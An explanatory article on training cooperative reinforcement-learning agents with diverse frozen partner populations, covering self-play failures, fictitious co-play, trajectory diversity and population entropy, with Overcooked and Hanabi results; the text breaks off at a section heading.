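# Training AI agents with diverse partner populations so that they cooperate with unfamiliar partners

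## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with new partners

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favor the actions that earn more of it. When a task needs two players, the easiest way to supply the second is to copy the first. This is called self-play, and it helped produce programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. In cooperative tasks, however, agents trained through self-play often work almost perfectly with their own copies but badly with anyone else, whether a person or an agent from a second run of the same training program. One family of remedies trains an agent with a varied population of partners, in the hope that it will also work well with partners it has never met.

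Researchers study this problem under two names, ad hoc teamwork and the newer zero-shot coordination. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: the agent cannot agree on anything with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change their policies, and everyone shares an objective, though teammates may also have private aims. They treat zero-shot coordination as the special case where all players receive identical rewards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used the term even more narrowly, for partners whose designers had also prepared them to meet strangers. Most later work applies it to any partner the agent has not trained with, including people, which is the useful sense here.

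### Two players, one score

In a two-player common-payoff game, both players observe the situation, each picks an action, the situation changes, and both receive the same reward. A policy is the rule by which a player picks: given what the player has observed so far, it assigns a probability to each available action. The value of a pairing is its expected return, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define as the expected sum of shared rewards over an episode. For policies a and b:

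J(a, b) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H]

Here r_t is the reward at step t and H is the last step. The expectation E averages over random starting positions, chance events in the game and the two policies' random choices. Many papers shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, but this doesn't change the argument.

Self-play searches for a policy a that maximizes J(a, a), its score when paired with a copy of itself, which is called its self-play return. Repeating the training from a different random seed may produce a different policy b, and J(a, b) is then a cross-play return. If the game's two roles differ, self-play trains a pair of policies together, one for each role. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) measures cross-play between two such pairs by averaging the scores from both ways of mixing them: (J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁,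 a₂)) / 2. A best response to b is the policy that scores highest with b, and a best response to a distribution of partners is the policy with the highest average score over them.

A small game shows how these quantities can differ. In each of ten rounds, two players each choose one of four meeting points (East, North, West, South). They score 1 when they match and 0 when they do not, and after each round both see where the other went. Suppose self-play from one seed produces pair A, which always goes East, and self-play from another seed produces pair B, which always goes West.

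| Total over ten rounds | Second player from pair A | Second player from pair B |
|---|---|---|
| First player from pair A | 10 | 0 |
| First player from pair B | 0 | 10 |

Both pairs have a perfect self-play return, and their cross-play return is zero. "Always East" and "always West" are conventions, equally workable ways to divide or time a joint task that work only if both partners follow the same one. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the everyday example of two agents who meet head-on and can pass on either side. Nothing in J(a, a) favors East over West, so which convention the agents learn depends on the random seed. There are also far more than four possible conventions. Any fixed itinerary of ten stops scores a perfect 10 if both players follow it, and there are 4¹⁰ such itineraries, a little over a million.

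The mixed pair may keep mismatching even though each player sees the other's choice. A person who went East and saw the partner at West would respond to the mismatch in the next round, but self-play gives a policy no practice at this. Once pair A has settled on East, mismatches stop occurring, so no reward depends any longer on what the policy does after one. Ni and colleagues make the general point that self-play optimizes a policy for the situations that two co-adapted policies produce together, and that a new partner produces different situations. A neural network's behavior on inputs so far from its training can be close to arbitrary.

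Go has the same mismatch between training and test, yet self-play works there. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) attributes the difference to the effect of a partner's or opponent's mistakes. In its competitive example, the program plans for the worst case, which would give it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human errs. In its cooperative example, the program aims for an outcome worth 8 points, but the human errs and both get 1, the lowest possible score. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) adds a reason from game theory. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players can follow different equilibria and lose nothing. In the meeting game, "both East" and "both West"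 are also equilibria, but the players lose everything if each follows a different one.

### Where researchers measure the failure

Three games recur in the experiments. Hanabi, which Bard and colleagues proposed as a test bed, is a cooperative card game whose players build five colored stacks in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own, which they learn about from hints. Each hint names a color or a rank, and the team shares a limited supply of hints. There are too few to describe every card, so good teams use conventions that give hints extra meaning.

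Bard and colleagues found that agents from independent training runs scored barely above zero when paired. Hu and colleagues later trained twelve versions of a strong self-play agent, varying the seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one mixed pairing, an agent used a color hint to mean "discard the first card," but its partner understood it as "play the second card."

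Part of that collapse comes from the varied network designs. For a test with people, Hu and colleagues picked a published self-play agent that did well in cross-play, scoring 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in seed. Twenty members of a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, averaged 9.15 points with this agent and 15.75 with one trained by Hu and colleagues' own method, which scrambles the card colors separately for each player during training so that conventions cannot easily depend on particular colors. The study is small, but it gives a reason for caution about cross-play scores, because agents from nearly identical runs can share habits that no person has.

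The field's standard test environment is Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use it. Two cooks share a grid kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20, so the score depends on how many soups they deliver in the time allowed. In some of the five standard layouts, the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. One layout splits the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a dish alone.

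Carroll and colleagues paired self-play agents with a human proxy, a policy trained by behavioral cloning to imitate recorded human play. The agents scored far lower than they did with copies of themselves, and they struggled to match even a simple imitation of human play in the same role. An imperfect partner lowers the best possible score, but that explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the proxy scored much higher with it. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

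Level-Based Foraging is the simplest of the three. In the version released with *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020), agents walk around a grid collecting food. Agents and food items have levels, and a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. Two level-1 agents must both stand next to a level-2 item and collect it at the same moment, so they have to agree on which item to collect and when.

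### Build partners, freeze them, train one agent with all of them

The population-based remedy has two stages. The designer first builds a partner population, a set of K policies p₁, …, p_K that differ in how they play. The designer then freezes these policies and trains a single new agent, the cooperator, to do well with all of them. In the usual form, training samples partners evenly and looks for the cooperator c that maximizes the average

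(1/K) · [J(c, p₁) + J(c, p₂) + … + J(c, p_K)]

which makes c a best response to the population. The test then pairs c with held-out partners, policies or people that were not in the population.

Freezing the partners is important because, as Strouse and colleagues point out, the cooperator must then adapt to them, since they will never adapt to it. Agents that all learn together, paired at random, gradually come to play alike. In the meeting game, such a group would end up at one point, because an agent that kept choosing another point would lose reward, and the result would be hardly better than self-play. Hu and colleagues report that training a population of agents did not produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi either.

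Suppose the meeting game has four frozen partners, each of which always goes to a different point. The cooperator does not know at the start which partner it has, so its best policy is to guess in the first round and then go wherever the partner last went. This earns 10 with one partner and 9 with each of the other three, an average of 9.25. That average is slightly below a perfect self-play return, but the policy works with any partner that always goes to the same point.

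The population has to be diverse enough for this to happen. Suppose it contains only the East and North partners. An agent that starts with East and then copies its partner's last choice earns 10 with the East partner and 9 with the North partner. A cruder policy, which tries East and switches permanently to North if that fails, earns the same, so the training score is the same for both. But with a partner who always goes West, the copying policy earns 9 and the cruder one earns nothing.

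Training with diverse partners assumes that the more of the strategy space a population covers, the more likely a new partner is to resemble one the cooperator has trained with, a premise that Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *POPGEN*. Getting that coverage is harder than it sounds. The simplest method is to rerun self-play with new seeds (fictitious co-play, an early and influential method, adds partly trained copies of each partner). Teiletche and colleagues tried plain reruns in a task very similar to the meeting game, with two agents moving freely among four equally good landmarks. They trained five populations of four policies each. On average, the policies in a population favored 2.8 different landmarks, and in one population all four favored West.

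### What the evidence has to settle

Teiletche and colleagues argue that a population of partners can vary a great deal in its movements and still lack one who plates and serves the food. For example, two cooks may take different routes through the kitchen while both only carry onions. In the meeting game, only the choice of East matters, not the route there, but in few tasks is it so clear which differences matter. A method that maximizes some measure of difference may therefore produce partners that differ in ways that don't matter.

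It is also unclear how many partners are enough. In Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked experiments, the average gain leveled off beyond four distinct partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports a strong correlation between population size and performance with new partners. These results need not conflict, since a kitchen with a handful of roles offers fewer conventions than a game with a million itineraries. A larger population is also harder to learn from, and a cooperator may fail to learn how to recognize the right partner even when the population contains it. In Ni and colleagues' signaling game, each partner has its own private code for the numbers 1 to 4. As the training pool grew, a single cooperator struggled to adapt and settled into one fixed, middling way of playing.

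Simulated partners may not resemble people. Teiletche and colleagues tested their cooperators only with scripted partners and say that a human study is still needed. Carroll and colleagues' human models predicted real players much less well than they predicted the proxy. People also adapt, which frozen partners may never do. For example, if the copying cooperator from the meeting game starts at East and a person who also copies their partner's last move starts at West, the two swap places every round and score nothing in ten rounds.

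## Fictitious co-play: independent partners and their past checkpoints

Fictitious co-play, proposed by Strouse and colleagues in 2021, is the simplest method that carries out both stages in full. It creates partners through ordinary self-play, so it needs no recordings of people and no measure of how much two partners differ. Many later methods replace only the way of making partners and keep the second stage almost unchanged.

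The name refers to fictitious self-play, a technique from competitive games in which an agent trains against past versions of its opponents as well as the latest ones. This keeps the agent from forgetting how to beat older opponents as it learns to beat the newest one. In a cooperative game, the past versions serve instead as less skilled teammates.

### Thirty-two runs, three checkpoints from each

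In stage one, Strouse and colleagues train 32 self-play agents with the same program, network design and kitchens, changing only the random seed. Each run lasts a billion steps, and the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current policy, every ten million steps. From each run they keep the untrained network, the final policy, and the checkpoint whose reward is closest to half the final policy's. This gives a pool of 96 policies.

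Fictitious co-play trains partners from different random seeds so that they learn different conventions. One of the five Overcooked kitchens, for example, is a ring-shaped corridor. Both cooks can circulate clockwise or both counterclockwise, and either works equally well, but cooks who go opposite ways block each other. One training run may settle on clockwise and another on counterclockwise. Each agent learns to play in all five kitchens, so a new seed can change several habits at once, such as which way the agent walks around the ring and which pot it uses where there are two.

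The checkpoints supply different levels of skill. An untrained network acts more or less at random, and a half-trained one completes some of the job. Experts rarely leave a task unfinished, so an agent that trains only with them gets little practice at finishing what a partner leaves undone. A half-trained network is still an imperfect substitute for a human beginner, because their mistakes have different causes. A person knows from the start that soup goes on a plate, but may press buttons slowly or not notice the second pot.

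The checkpoints require no extra training, since the runs pass through these stages anyway. The runs themselves take a lot of computation, with 32 of them using 32 billion steps of play before the cooperator trains for another billion.

### One policy for the whole pool

In stage two, the program freezes the 96 policies. At the start of each episode it draws one of them at random, with equal chances, and the cooperator plays the whole episode with it. If p(k, start), p(k, half) and p(k, end) are the three checkpoints from run k, the average return that the cooperator c has to maximize becomes

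(1/96) · Σₖ [J(c, p(k, start)) + J(c, p(k, half)) + J(c, p(k, end))]

where the sum runs over k = 1, …, 32.

All partners are equally likely to be drawn, but those with whom the cooperator can gain more points have more influence on the result. Gaining 40 points with one partner outweighs losing 20 with another, so a cooperator can have a high average score and still do badly with a few members of the pool. Some later methods therefore draw the difficult partners more often. The make-up of the pool also affects the result. A third of all episodes are with untrained networks, and the main way to earn points with those is for the cooperator to do most of the cooking itself.

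The cooperator also never learns directly which partner it has drawn. This puts a ceiling on its score, for a pool of any size K:

max over c of (1/K) · Σₖ J(c, pₖ) ≤ (1/K) · Σₖ [max over c of J(c, pₖ)]

On the right-hand side, a different specialist plays with each partner, while on the left a single policy has to play with all of them. The difference between the two is the performance lost by not knowing who the partner is.

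### Working out who the partner is

A single policy can get close to this ceiling, for example, in the meeting game from the previous section, which gives one point for each match over ten rounds. Suppose the pool has two equally likely partners, one that always goes East and one that always goes West.

| Cooperator | With "always East" | With "always West" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes East | 10 | 0 | 5 |
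| Picks East or West by coin toss each round | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Starts East, then goes where the partner last went | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| A specialist for each partner | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No policy without memory can average more than 5 here. If it goes East with probability q in every round and West otherwise, it scores 10q with the first partner and 10(1 − q) with the second, so the average is 5 for any q. A policy that remembers one move averages 9.5, losing half a point on average because its first guess is wrong half the time.

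An ideal policy behaves as if it kept a probability for each partner in the pool and updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule. In this game the rule is

P(partner k | moves so far) ∝ (1/K) · pₖ(first move) · pₖ(second move) · …

where pₖ(move) is the probability that partner k makes that move, and the symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. With perfectly consistent partners, a single round settles the question. With clumsier ones it takes longer. Suppose the first partner goes East 80 percent of the time and West otherwise, and the second does the reverse. A cooperator that knew its partner would average 8 points over the ten rounds. Copying the partner's last move now averages only 6.6, because the cooperator also copies the slips. Going where the partner has gone most often so far averages 7.2. Once the pool contains partners of uneven skill, then, a longer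 memory pays.

Training rewards the cooperator for any use of past observations that raises the score, but nobody programs this ideal calculation into it. A network with memory may or may not learn something similar.

The calculation also fails outside the pool. If a partner always goes North, which neither training partner ever does, both products in Bayes' rule are zero and the rule gives no answer. As with the two-partner pool in the previous section, a policy that copies its partner would still earn 9 points here, but training does not favor it over a cruder policy that would earn nothing.

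Adding untrained checkpoints does not fix this. Suppose the pool gains a third partner that picks one of the four points at random. The cooperator now sometimes sees a partner go North in training, but that partner's next move is random again. All four choices therefore have the same expected score, 0.25, and the cooperator still has no reason to learn to go North. The pool needs a partner that prefers North, even a clumsy one, and only another self-play run can supply it. At least in a game this simple, adding partners of different skill levels does not make up for missing conventions. In a kitchen, though, a cooperator that has learned to step aside for cooks coming from two directions may well do so for a third.

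### When agents with memory keep track of their partners

Strouse and colleagues give the cooperator a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step of play to the next. The cooperator could use this to infer what its partner is like. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether recurrent agents do so.

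The partners could do two jobs in Overcooked, filling the pot and serving the soup, and differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions on each job. The cooperator, a recurrent network, had an extra action that told the partner which job to do. It received no information about the partner's speeds, and training rewarded it only for soup. In five kitchens, with partners that had new combinations of speeds, it did better overall than both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they did faster.

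The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the hidden state. At the start of an episode the classifiers did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on. Accuracy stayed much lower for agents that had met the same range of partners but could not assign jobs. It was even lower than for agents that had trained with just one partner. For the network to remember partners well, an agent therefore had to be able to use the information as well as meet varied partners.

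In ordinary Overcooked, a cook can't give the other an order but can decide which job to leave for the other, so a fictitious co-play agent has some reason to keep track of its partner. It is uncertain how far the result from Mon-Williams and colleagues carries over, because the partners in their experiment differed in speed, not convention. Estimating how fast somebody works may be much easier than working out a code or a route. A second experiment suggests that agents can learn about a partner from quite indirect evidence. Agents that could see only their own square and what they were carrying still averaged 9.4 soups per episode with new partners, which differed in how often they acted at random. Agents trained with one partner averaged 5.8, and agents without memory averaged 1.1.

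Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in a large benchmark, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They used a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only a small area around itself and the recipe keeps changing. They recorded new agents as they learned to play with each of 80 partners, some of which came from fictitious co-play. Then they trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on these recordings. In one method, the network learned to imitate the recorded actions in order, so that it might pick up the process of improvement. In the other, it learned to predict what the fully trained agent would have done.

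Neither method adapted to scripted partners missing from the recordings. In familiar kitchens, the two methods averaged returns of 8.1 and 7.4, and an agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. Scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner. Neither longer histories, larger networks, direct access to the partner's actions, nor replacing the transformer with a recurrent network changed these results.

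One of the four families of scripted partners could do the whole job alone, and in four of the six familiar kitchens it earned close to 40 points almost regardless of its partner. In those same kitchens, the two least capable families earned nothing with either trained method. The near tie with random play in the average scores therefore comes partly from partners that needed no help and partly from partners that neither trained method helped to score. The flat curves are stronger evidence than the averages, and they stayed largely flat when Jing and colleagues switched to unfamiliar partners trained with reinforcement learning, although scores were then somewhat higher.

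This does not refute fictitious co-play. Its cooperator plays with its partners during training and sees the results of its own guesses, whereas these networks learned from recordings of others' play. Training on recordings can also work. *CooT* (2025), which trains a transformer to predict the best response from recent play with a partner, reports strong results in Overcooked, with the largest advantage in the kitchens that demand the most coordination. But the benchmark does show that a network with enough memory and enough varied partners in its data will not necessarily infer how a new partner behaves.

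### Tests with agents the cooperator had not met

Strouse and colleagues compared their cooperator with three alternatives: an agent from self-play, an agent from a group of 32 trained together in random pairings, and an agent trained with a behavioral clone of human players. All four agents played with three groups of test partners. The first was a human proxy, cloned from recordings not used in training. The second consisted of 60 self-play agents trained from new seeds, with four network designs and at three stages of training. The third was a handful of untrained networks. The cooperator from fictitious co-play delivered the most soups with all three groups, even with the human proxy, which was the same kind of clone that the third alternative had trained with.

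The researchers then changed the pool to find out which part mattered. In one version they removed the past checkpoints and kept only the 32 final policies. In another they varied the partners' networks, giving some no memory and some much narrower layers. The numbers below are average deliveries per episode across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full method | Without past checkpoints | With varied networks | Varied networks, no past checkpoints |
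|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 60 self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Including past checkpoints made by far the largest difference. Varying the partners' networks added no benefit when the pool included checkpoints, but recovered some of the performance lost when they were removed. In that case, varied networks may also have helped by widening the range of skill in the pool, since a narrow network, or one without memory, may play worse.

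Removing the checkpoints also shrinks the pool from 96 policies to 32, which could explain the drop, but a separate experiment makes that unlikely. In that experiment, Strouse and colleagues varied the number of self-play runs, kept three checkpoints from each, and tested every cooperator with the human proxy.

| Self-play runs | Policies in the pool | Deliveries with the human proxy |
|---|---|---|
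| 4 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 24 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 48 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 96 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 192 | 10.4 |
| 128 | 384 | 10.8 |

Training with twelve policies of mixed skill gave 8.4 deliveries, compared with 4.7 for 32 experts. Going from 4 runs to 32 added about two deliveries, but going from 32 to 128 made no clear difference, since results varied by around half a delivery across seeds of the cooperator. With this test partner, a range of skill helped more than a large number of independent runs. The comparison is slightly uneven, because one experiment removes all the past checkpoints while the other always keeps at least four runs. The result is still striking because the method is often described in terms of conventions.

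The result with untrained networks is less impressive than it looks. A third of the training pool consisted of untrained networks, and the test partners were also untrained networks, with different seeds. Strouse and colleagues say that the good score may not be surprising, and they were more struck by how badly the other agents did. An untrained partner has no convention to recognize, so the test mostly measures whether the cooperator can deliver soup on its own. The test with the 60 self-play agents has a similar problem. The same program produced these agents and the training partners, and a third of the 60 were untrained and another third half-trained.

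Only the network designs were new, so the test was fairly mild. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) proposes a harder test that pairs agents from several implementations of the same method. The implementations differ in technical details, so agents cannot do well merely through habits shared by agents from a single program.

That leaves the human proxy as the only test partner with a different origin, and it is imperfect. It learned from half of a collection of five recorded games per kitchen. A clone trained on so little data probably plays clumsily, which favors a cooperator that has practiced with clumsy partners. The best evidence that the checkpoints matter beyond these simulations is that they also proved critical when Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with 114 people.

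### Partners that never adapt

Freezing the partners prepares the cooperator to follow a person's lead, which Strouse and colleagues regard as a strength, but gives it no practice in leading.

In a variant of the meeting game, a match at East is worth 2 points and a match anywhere else is still worth 1. A partner might accept either East or West but start at West. A cooperator that follows will settle at West and score 1 point per round. One that holds out at East for a round or two could bring the partner over and score nearly twice as much. But if every training partner sticks to one location, holding out only loses points, so training removes the habit.

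*ConventionPlay* (2026) addresses this by giving the partners hidden capabilities, so that the cooperator has to explore what its current partner can do. The aim is for the cooperator to then steer the pair toward the most efficient convention both can follow. Someone still has to build partners with more than one convention. Fictitious co-play does not deliberately produce such partners, because self-play gives an agent no reason to learn a second convention once the first one works.

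Training with fixed partners can also make a cooperator overconfident about which partner it has. In the original meeting game, one policy may copy the partner's last move, while another decides after the first round which partner it has and never revises that decision. Both average 9.5 with the two frozen partners. If the partner moves from East to West halfway through, the first policy loses one round and the second loses five. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) found a similar problem in Overcooked. When the study replaced the partner mid-episode, an agent that could not revise its belief about the partner kept responding to the old one, and its reward dropped in the second half.

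Putting such changes into training can fix this. Mon-Williams and colleagues did so in half of their training episodes. In tests where a partner that was fast at filling pots suddenly became fast at serving, their cooperator reassigned the jobs and the rate of soup production recovered. But such a partner changes only once, on a schedule the cooperator cannot affect, and still does not respond to what the cooperator does.

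### How far seeds can reach

Nothing in stage one steers a run away from a convention that earlier runs have found. In the four-landmark experiment of Teiletche and colleagues, populations of four runs covered 2.8 landmarks on average. That is close to the expected number if each run had picked a landmark uniformly at random, which is 4 · (1 − (3/4)⁴), or about 2.7.

If four conventions are equally likely, 32 independent self-play runs have only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of missing at least one of them. But if self-play arrives at a convention in only 1 percent of runs, a pool of 32 runs has a 72 percent chance of lacking it, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of including it. How often self-play finds a convention may also be unrelated to how often people use it. A habit that seems obvious to a person, such as always keeping to the right, might almost never emerge from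 training.

Policies trained from different seeds may sometimes differ little. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five independent runs and found that they did about as well with one another as with their own copies. This is useful if the agents only have to share the road with each other, but as training partners they would add little variety in conventions. In Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues found that 20 self-play policies spent most of their effort fetching onions and putting them into the pot, and a negligible share serving. These policies may simply have been poorly trained, but if a role is missing from all the runs, earlier checkpoints will not supply it, because they are just less skilled at the same roles.

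This also makes the plateau at 32 runs hard to interpret. The first 32 runs may cover everything an agent needs to cooperate with the human proxy in these five kitchens, or the additional 96 may equally have mostly repeated what the first 32 had found. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it counts runs rather than the different ways of playing they produced.

Strouse and colleagues warned that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population of partners, and that choosing partners by hand takes time and can introduce the researchers' own biases. One of the remedies they suggested was an additional training objective that explicitly rewards partners for behaving differently from one another.

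## Making partners differ in their actions: trajectory diversity and population entropy

An extra objective of the kind Strouse and colleagues suggested usually takes a simple form. Each partner still learns through self-play, but the training program adds a diversity term, so that the partner maximizes

J(pₖ, pₖ) + α · (how much the partners' behavior differs)

where the weight α sets how many points a unit of difference is worth. The methods in this section calculate the difference from the partners' action probabilities alone. A program can read these off any policy in any game, without information about which actions matter.

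### Comparing whole trajectories

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced the first such method for partner populations, known as TrajeDi. A trajectory τ is the full record of an episode, with every state and every action. TrajeDi builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how well one could tell from a single trajectory which partner produced it:

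JSD(p₁, …, p_K) = (1/K) · Σₖ Σ_τ P(τ | pₖ) · ln[P(τ | pₖ) / P̄(τ)]

Here P(τ | pₖ) is the probability that partner k and its copy produce trajectory τ, and P̄(τ) is the average of this probability over all K partners. The divergence is 0 when all partners behave alike and reaches its maximum, ln K, when no two partners ever produce the same trajectory.

Take one round of the meeting game, and suppose the players now have to walk to their meeting point. Two partners both go East, one by a northern path and the other by a southern path. Each trajectory has probability 1 under one partner and 0 under the other, so its average probability is ½ and the divergence is

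½ · ln(1 / ½) + ½ · ln(1 / ½) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

If one partner goes East and the other West, the calculation is unchanged and still gives ln 2. But a cooperator that always goes East matches both partners in the first population and only one in the second.

Changing even one action in a long episode makes two trajectories different, which is enough for the divergence to reach its maximum of ln 2. TrajeDi therefore adds a discount γ between 0 and 1. For each step t, it recalculates the probability of the partner's actions, raising the probability of the action at step s to the power γ^|t − s|. It then averages the resulting logarithms over all t. With γ = 1 this is the ordinary divergence, and with γ = 0 only the action at step t counts.

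Suppose two deterministic partners differ in one action out of 100 and would act alike in every other situation. Their divergence is ln 2 with γ = 1 but only (ln 2)/100, about 0.007, with γ = 0. Intermediate values of γ give credit mostly to nearby steps. With γ = 0.5, an action of probability 0.01 counts as 0.01 at its own step but as 0.01^(1/32), about 0.87, five steps away, where it has little effect.

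The discount makes the measure depend on how much of an episode differs, not on whether the difference affects the score. A long detour can change many steps without affecting the score, while playing a card in Hanabi instead of discarding it changes only one step but can affect the score. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) points out that, without a discount, policies can satisfy this kind of diversity term by differing at a single step, especially in games with several agents, which have many possible trajectories.

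### Training the partners and the cooperator together

A short paper under the same title by Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) gives the full objective. Unlike fictitious co-play, TrajeDi trains the partners and the cooperator c at the same time, maximizing

Σₖ [J(c, pₖ) + J(pₖ, pₖ)] + J(c, c) + α · JSD_γ(p₁, …, p_K)

where JSD_γ is the discounted divergence. Because J(c, pₖ) is part of the partners' objective too, they learn to suit the cooperator. With two partners that reach East by different paths and a cooperator that goes East, all five returns in one round of the meeting game are 1, and the total with γ = 1 is 5 + 0.69α. If one partner goes to West instead, the cooperator can match only one of them and the total is 4 + 0.69α. The population with the harmless difference wins by a full point, whatever the value of α.

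This makes sense for zero-shot coordination as Hu and colleagues defined it, where the test partners come from separate runs of the same method. Those runs need to arrive at the same convention, and a convention that tolerates variation in how partners play is a natural candidate. The test game in the short paper has only one such convention. One player picks one of ten rows, the other picks one of ten columns, and both receive the number where they cross. Eight of the rows each score 1 with a different column. The other two rows both score 1 with the first column, so two partners can choose different rows there and still score 1.

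Lupu and colleagues used TrajeDi to train 50 populations of two partners, each with its own cooperator. For comparison, they trained 50 cooperators with populations that lacked the diversity term and 50 ordinary self-play agents. All the agents earned the perfect score with copies of themselves. The TrajeDi cooperators also scored perfectly with one another, because they had all settled on the first column. The agents in the other two groups did only slightly better than chance when paired across runs. Those two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that joint training with a population can easily collapse into plain self-play if nothing keeps the partners different.

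Lupu and colleagues then tried the method in Hanabi, starting with agents from the color-scrambling method of Hu and colleagues. These are their average scores out of 25:

| Agent | With its own copy | With agents from separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.24 | 23.65 |
| Cooperator trained with a population | 24.17 | 23.66 |
| Cooperator trained with a TrajeDi population | 24.22 | 24.09 |

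The population alone made almost no difference to cross-play scores, while the diversity term raised them by about 0.4 points. The reported uncertainties are all below 0.1, so the gain is probably real. But it is small, the agents already worked well together, and all the test partners came from the same training method. Neither experiment tested the cooperator with a person or with a partner that followed a different convention.

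### The entropy of the average partner

In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) compare partners one state at a time. Their method, MEP, aims to make each partner vary its own actions and to make the partners differ from one another.

The entropy H(p) = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a), summed over the actions a, covers the first wish. It is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and highest for one that picks at random. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a)/q(a)] covers the second, since it grows as q gives less probability to the actions that p takes. Zhao and colleagues add the two averages and call the result population diversity:

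PD = (1/K) · Σₖ H(pₖ) + (1/K²) · Σⱼ Σₖ KL(pⱼ, pₖ)

This sum is awkward to maximize because computing it takes K² comparisons, and it becomes infinite if one partner takes an action that another never takes. Zhao and colleagues therefore maximize the entropy of the population's mean policy, p̄(a) = (1/K) · Σₖ pₖ(a). They call this entropy, H(p̄), population entropy. Computing it takes only K evaluations, and it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions.

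A short proof links the two quantities. The divergence KL(pⱼ, pₖ) equals −Σ pⱼ(a) · ln pₖ(a) minus the entropy H(pⱼ). Averaged over all pairs, these subtracted entropies cancel the first part of PD, which leaves

PD = −Σₐ p̄(a) · (1/K) · Σₖ ln pₖ(a)

An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

PD ≥ −Σₐ p̄(a) · ln p̄(a) = H(p̄)

Raising population entropy thus raises a floor under population diversity. But the floor applies to the sum of the two parts, and either part can supply it. With two partners and two actions, left and right:

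| Chance of going left, partner 1 / partner 2 | Average individual entropy | Average pairwise divergence | Population diversity | Population entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.69 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first pair have opposite habits and the last pair both choose left or right with equal probability, but in all three rows the mean policy goes left half the time and has entropy ln 2. Population entropy equals the average individual entropy plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the partners' action probabilities at that state. A population can therefore raise it by making partners differ from each other or by making each partner more random, and the training signal is the same in both cases.

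In training, the program repeatedly draws one partner, lets it play with its own copy and adds −α · ln p̄(a) to the reward for each action a. The rarer an action is in the population, the larger the bonus. Zhao and colleagues measured how the weight α changed population entropy in the five standard Overcooked kitchens:

| Kitchen | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room (one small shared room) | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
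| Asymmetric Advantages (each cook is closer to different things) | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| Coordination Ring (a ring-shaped corridor) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Forced Coordination (neither cook can serve a dish alone) | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Counter Circuit (cooks can pass onions over a central counter) | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.79 |

A cook has six possible actions, so the highest possible entropy is ln 6, or 1.79. In Counter Circuit with α = 0.04, the partners' average policy was therefore almost uniformly random. Disagreement among five partners can account for at most ln 5, or 1.61, of the entropy, so at least some of them must have been acting randomly themselves. For their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used α = 0.04 only in Forced Coordination and 0.01 elsewhere. At 0.01, entropy barely rose in Asymmetric Advantages and fell slightly in Coordination Ring.

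Recordings of the partners' play also showed mixed results. The five pairs followed similar routines without the bonus and more varied ones with it, but some of the variety looked like noise. For example, one cook threw an onion into a random spot.

### Tests in Overcooked

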